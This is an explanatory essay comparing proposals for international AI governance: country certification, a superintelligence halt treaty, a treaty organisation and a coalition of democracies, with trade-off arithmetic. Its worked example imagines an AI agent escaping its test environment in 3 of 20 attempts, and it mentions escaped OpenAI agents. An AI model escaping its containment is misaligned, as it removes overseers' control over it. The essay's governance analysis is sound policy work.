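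## Proposed AI bodies compared

Under most proposals for new AI bodies, national authorities would still deal with developers directly. The proposals differ more over what should happen if a national authority fails or its government refuses to take part.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries restrict trade with any country whose AI regulator falls short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the most advanced AI development everywhere, in an agreement led by the United States and China. Jianyun Huang, a Chinese legal scholar writing in Völkerrechtsblog, calls for a treaty organisation with binding standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a coalition of democracies that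 would share chips with its members and deny them to adversaries.

| | Certification of countries | Halt agreement | Treaty organisation | Coalition of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What binds | National laws that meet an international standard | A treaty that bans large training runs and some research | A framework convention, then protocols with binding standards | National laws, plus conditions of membership |
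| Who checks | An international body audits regulators, and regulators check companies | An international agency, alongside American and Chinese intelligence | The organisation | Independent testers, and evaluators who work inside companies |
| Who penalises | Other members, through trade limits | Members, through sanctions and possibly stronger action | Not specified | Home governments, and members that withhold chips from outsiders |
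| What national authorities must do | License developers and data centres, and block uncertified imports | Find chips, police research and admit inspectors | Write the standards into law | Require tests and block dangerous releases |
| Who could capture it | Companies that supply the expertise, or states with the largest markets | The American and Chinese governments | Developers with a voice on its advisory council | Leading American developers, or the American government |

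### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than the developers within them. To be certified, a country would need laws that met the international standard and a regulator able to enforce them.

In one version, those laws would require three kinds of licence: one to train and release any model above a threshold such as 10^24 calculations, one to operate as a company that trains models on a large scale, and one to run a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre operator could lose its licence for selling computing power to an unlicensed developer, which would help to enforce the other two.

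Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. This resembles the American aviation ratings, but an airliner is much easier to identify than an AI model. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped write the software in a washing machine. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to adapt. The rule would probably work better for direct access to a foreign model than for products made with its help.

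Trade limits often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that impose the limits, so a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. They admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if a few key markets left, others could follow.

The organisation could also inspect companies for governments that lacked the staff to do it, while those governments kept the power to punish. Countries with leading developers would do their own inspections, partly to keep trade secrets away from foreign inspectors.

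### Halting the most advanced work

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want to prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

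The 2025 agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones with that much computation.

Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second per chip, they would need about five years to do 10^24 calculations, but only 18 days to do 10^22. The rule would make an illegal large run very slow, but someone with an unmonitored cluster could still carry out a smaller run without the required approval.

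Limits on computing power alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

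The proposal's two versions have different governing councils. In the 2025 paper, the council begins with only the United States and China. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. If all 15 members voted, eight could approve a surprise inspection. In an emergency, the agency's director could change the computing limits immediately, for up to 30 days without the council's approval, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires six months' notice.

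Washington and Beijing would presumably prefer the two-member council, where neither could be outvoted. Most other countries would have more reason to join the version with elected members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither great power is currently willing to halt AI development, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Treaty organisations and company proposals

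Huang's article appeared in July 2026, eight days after 29 countries signed the agreement that created the World AI Cooperation Organization. Huang uses the same name for a much stronger proposed body, which would set binding standards for high-risk AI, monitor compliance and help settle disputes. Separate protocols could create a facility to evaluate frontier models and a consortium to share computing power.

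Equal standing for every state would give poorer countries more influence than they would have in a council of two. An advisory council would also give developers, affected communities and governments an equal voice. This would bring in technical knowledge, but a third of the council would give companies strong influence over advice in which they have a direct interest. Huang refers repeatedly to enforcement but names no penalty, so the organisation's strength would depend on protocols that governments have yet to write.

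Amodei's plan begins with national law. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. They could work for a public agency or for private organisations it authorised. The government could block or reverse a release, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The democracies in Amodei's coalition would coordinate these rules internationally, and other countries could join the coalition if they met its standards.

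In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei also called for coordination with authoritarian governments where possible and verifiable. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing legislation that included limits on how quickly AI could improve itself, but still wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it sought an agreement with China.

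OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a plan for American federal law. Khan (2026), in a work of the same title, notes that OpenAI's plan appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI security. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders made a more ambitious international proposal, for something like the IAEA for superintelligence. In September 2026, Sam Altman asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring frontier models, which would require only a standards body.

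Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. With present methods, such checks are more realistic for a duty to test a finished model than for a limit on how a company trains one.

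*US China Trade Talks Should Pave Way for AI Safety Treaty* makes a more limited proposal, which builds on the existing network of testing institutes. The network would include China and would decide whether a model was safe. Governments would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate. The institutes' judgments would then have consequences that they lack today, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as a safe model.

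### One failed test under three designs

Suppose that under an international standard, every frontier model should pass an independent test before release, without once escaping its test environment. A developer in Norland submits a new AI agent, which escapes in 3 of 20 attempts. The developer says it has fixed the flaw and wants to release the agent next week without another test. Norland's technology minister is inclined to allow this.

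An advisory panel might never hear about the failure, because the tester's contract could make the result confidential. If it did hear, it could publish a warning, but the minister would still decide. The UN panel took two months to produce its brief on the escaped OpenAI agents. A panel working at that speed would not publish anything until Norland's agent had been on sale for weeks.

A standards body could instead require its members to follow a standard or publicly explain why they haven't, known as "comply or explain". Britain has used this approach for the governance of listed companies since the early 1990s. The European Banking Authority applies it to national bank supervisors, which normally have two months to say whether they will follow new guidelines. If a supervisor refuses, the authority publishes that fact.

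None of the main AI proposals relies on this method. Huang's post on Völkerrechtsblog comes closest, since Huang credits the duty to report differences from aviation standards with creating a culture of compliance. This probably overstates the duty's effect, because countries with weak aviation regulators can also lose access to foreign airports.

Norland's regulator would have to order a second test or explain why it had not, perhaps by saying that the developer had already fixed the flaw. Insurers and foreign buyers would at least learn that the agent had failed, and opposition politicians could ask for the evidence. But the standards body could not reject a poor explanation. In 2010, Sridhar Arcot and colleagues reported that British companies increasingly followed their governance code but often gave standard explanations when they did not. The regulator's explanation would be much more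 useful if it had to be published before the agent's release, along with the test results.

Under the certification plan, Norland's own licensing law should stop the release. The international organisation would step in only if the regulator waived the second test. Its auditors would then examine the regulator's decision, and its board could withdraw Norland's certificate. If it did, other members would stop buying Norland's AI and might stop selling it chips. As with the American aviation ratings, companies that had done nothing wrong would also lose business.

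Whether this threat would deter Norland depends partly on what share of its AI exports goes to member countries. Suppose the early release is worth €1 billion to Norland, its AI exports earn €1 billion a month, and losing the certificate would shut it out of members' markets for six months. Suppose also that the chance of auditors discovering the waiver is 0.8, and the chance of members then acting is 0.5. If members buy all of Norland's AI exports, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × €6 billion = €2.4 billion, which exceeds the value of the early release. If they buy only 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to €720 million, and Norland can still expect to gain from the waiver.

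Norland breaks even when members buy about 42 per cent of its exports. If certification required trade limits, and this made members certain to act, the figure would fall to about 21 per cent. Automatic penalties could therefore compensate for a smaller membership. They would still come late, because the agent would be on sale while the auditors investigated. A power to suspend the certificate temporarily would help, but it could also hurt a country that had done nothing wrong.

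Under the halt agreement, Norland would have broken the rules by allowing the agent's training run. Under Amodei's plan, Norland's government could block its release, but if the government refused, it would face only pressure from the rest of the coalition.

The United States and China could both act on a failed test today. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* notes that China could use its existing approval process. Neither government has agreed to let an international body decide when it should use these powers.

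### If the United States or China stays out

| Design | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | It can publish, but may not see unpublished results from most leading developers | It can publish, but knows less about Chinese models |
| Comply-or-explain body | American regulators owe no explanation | Chinese regulators owe no explanation |
| Certification with trade limits | Members must give up American AI or make an exception for it | Countries that rely on Chinese suppliers may refuse to join |
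| Halt agreement | Most leading developers carry on | Chinese developers catch up and then carry on |
| Coalition of democracies | It loses its main source of chip designs and frontier models | It can operate, but Chinese developers remain outside its rules |

Certification would quickly become hard to enforce if the United States refused to join. A hospital in a member country might already depend on an American model, and that country's government would have to either end the hospital's access or exempt the supplier. If enough governments granted exemptions, other uncertified countries would ask for them too.

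Countries that buy little Chinese AI would find it easier to exclude China, but threatening to do so would have less effect on Beijing's behaviour. According to Tech Policy Press, China has not approved any American models for domestic use, and American authorities are moving towards restrictions on Chinese ones. Each market is already mostly closed to the other country's models, so neither country can use the threat of closing its market against the other.

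Wider trade limits would hurt the target country more, but they would also hurt the countries that imposed them. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers earned more in China than at home when Washington was using trade to pressure Beijing. Companies also rerouted their supply chains around the tariffs. An AI body that relied on trade limits would need members to stop goods from arriving through third countries.

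The halt agreement needs both the United States and China from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to bring in the rest of the world by offering access to AI infrastructure to countries that join and imposing sanctions on those that refuse.

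Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, each government has to believe that the other will hold back. Suppose each values mutual restraint at 10, racing while the other holds back at 8, and a race between them at 0. Holding back alone is worth −20. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice only if

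10p − 20(1 − p) ≥ 8p

which requires p to be at least 0.91. Few governments are that sure of a rival. If inspections gave enough warning to reduce the damage from −20 to −5, a probability of 0.71 would be enough. Better verification could therefore make restraint possible without any penalty. But if a government would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, it would also need to fear a penalty.

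### Sovereignty and concentrated power

The American objection to global governance applies most strongly to the halt agreement. On a council of 15, eight other governments could send inspectors into an American laboratory even if Washington voted against it. Scher and colleagues reply that anyone who built superintelligence would threaten everyone, so no country could treat it as a purely domestic matter. That is a good argument if the danger is as great as they believe. It is less convincing for ordinary product safety, where a country can ban a model at home without controlling its development abroad.

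Under certification, each country would keep its own regulator and could choose how to meet the standard. Amodei similarly promises that coalition members would keep full authority over their own affairs. These promises would mean less to a small country than to a large one. A small country might have the legal right to refuse, but little choice in practice if it could not withstand losing its chips or its export markets.

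Beijing has a different complaint about Amodei's approach. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept safety rules that they regard as a way to keep their country behind.

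Some critics worry more about the power governments would gain over their own citizens. To enforce the halt, officials would have to track chips and monitor training runs and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards.

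This comparison assumes that the agreement would work. If it collapsed after ten years, governments might keep the surveillance powers and still build superintelligence.

Companies could also gain too much influence over a new body. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that AI providers increasingly set the standards for their own systems. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, where environmental, social and economic groups have equal voting power, so industry can supply expertise without controlling the result. Two of the twelve authors on the Trager paper worked for Microsoft, which illustrates how hard it is to separate experts from industry.

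Embedded evaluators would see more than outside testers, but they might come to share the outlook of the people they worked beside. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but when David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision for its president in 2009, he found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating evaluators between companies and letting them report directly to a regulator would reduce the risk.

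### Whether the nuclear model fits

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argue that countries have governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. But that record does not show whether AI needs a nuclear-style inspectorate.

An article in Lawfare points out that AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, cost almost nothing to copy. Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to control chips instead, and to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. This answers much of the objection, but only while training needs large numbers of chips.

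The political conditions differ too. Trager and colleagues note that the five permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those governments disagree more about AI, and some might use inspections to learn a rival's secrets, as states are believed to have done through the IAEA. The certification plan reduces this risk by keeping foreign inspectors out of the leading laboratories, but other countries would then have to trust inspections by the American or Chinese regulator.

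Nuclear controls have also failed in ways that would be unacceptable under a ban on superintelligence. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after joining. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges this record and sets a stricter aim, because it assumes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. The treaty's parties would have to help stop development in countries that had never signed, or at least not obstruct others that tried. As a last resort, they could go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project. Disrupting a project in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

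Delay could make this approach harder still. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, before AI could do much of the work of improving AI. After that, they thought, governments would also need to control how people ran existing models, which would be more intrusive. By September 2026, Amodei was describing a sharp acceleration since the summer, driven mainly by AI's growing ability to build its successors. The limits in the 2025 draft may therefore already be too narrow for its purpose.

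### The cost of slower innovation

All these designs would delay some useful products, but by very different amounts. The halt agreement could postpone more capable general models for decades, along with any medical or scientific advances that depended on them. The Lawfare article calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" for this reason. Amodei also rejects a halt, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might get ahead.

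Scher and colleagues would exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They acknowledge that their proposal would still mean giving up other benefits of AI, but think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies this. Someone who put the chance at one in a million might reasonably disagree. The disagreement is mostly about how large the risk is and whether a shorter delay would reduce it enough.

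A testing rule would cost much less, but a badly chosen test can take up effort without making anyone safer. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this happen under its own voluntary policies. If the list of requirements is rigid, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95 per cent of the work while serious risks go unnoticed. Amodei would therefore limit mandatory tests to four kinds of severe risk.

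Trager and colleagues also argue that common standards would give developers access to an international market with consistent rules. A developer that now faces different tests in the European Union, South Korea and Norland might save time if all three accepted the same test, but not if each also required its own.
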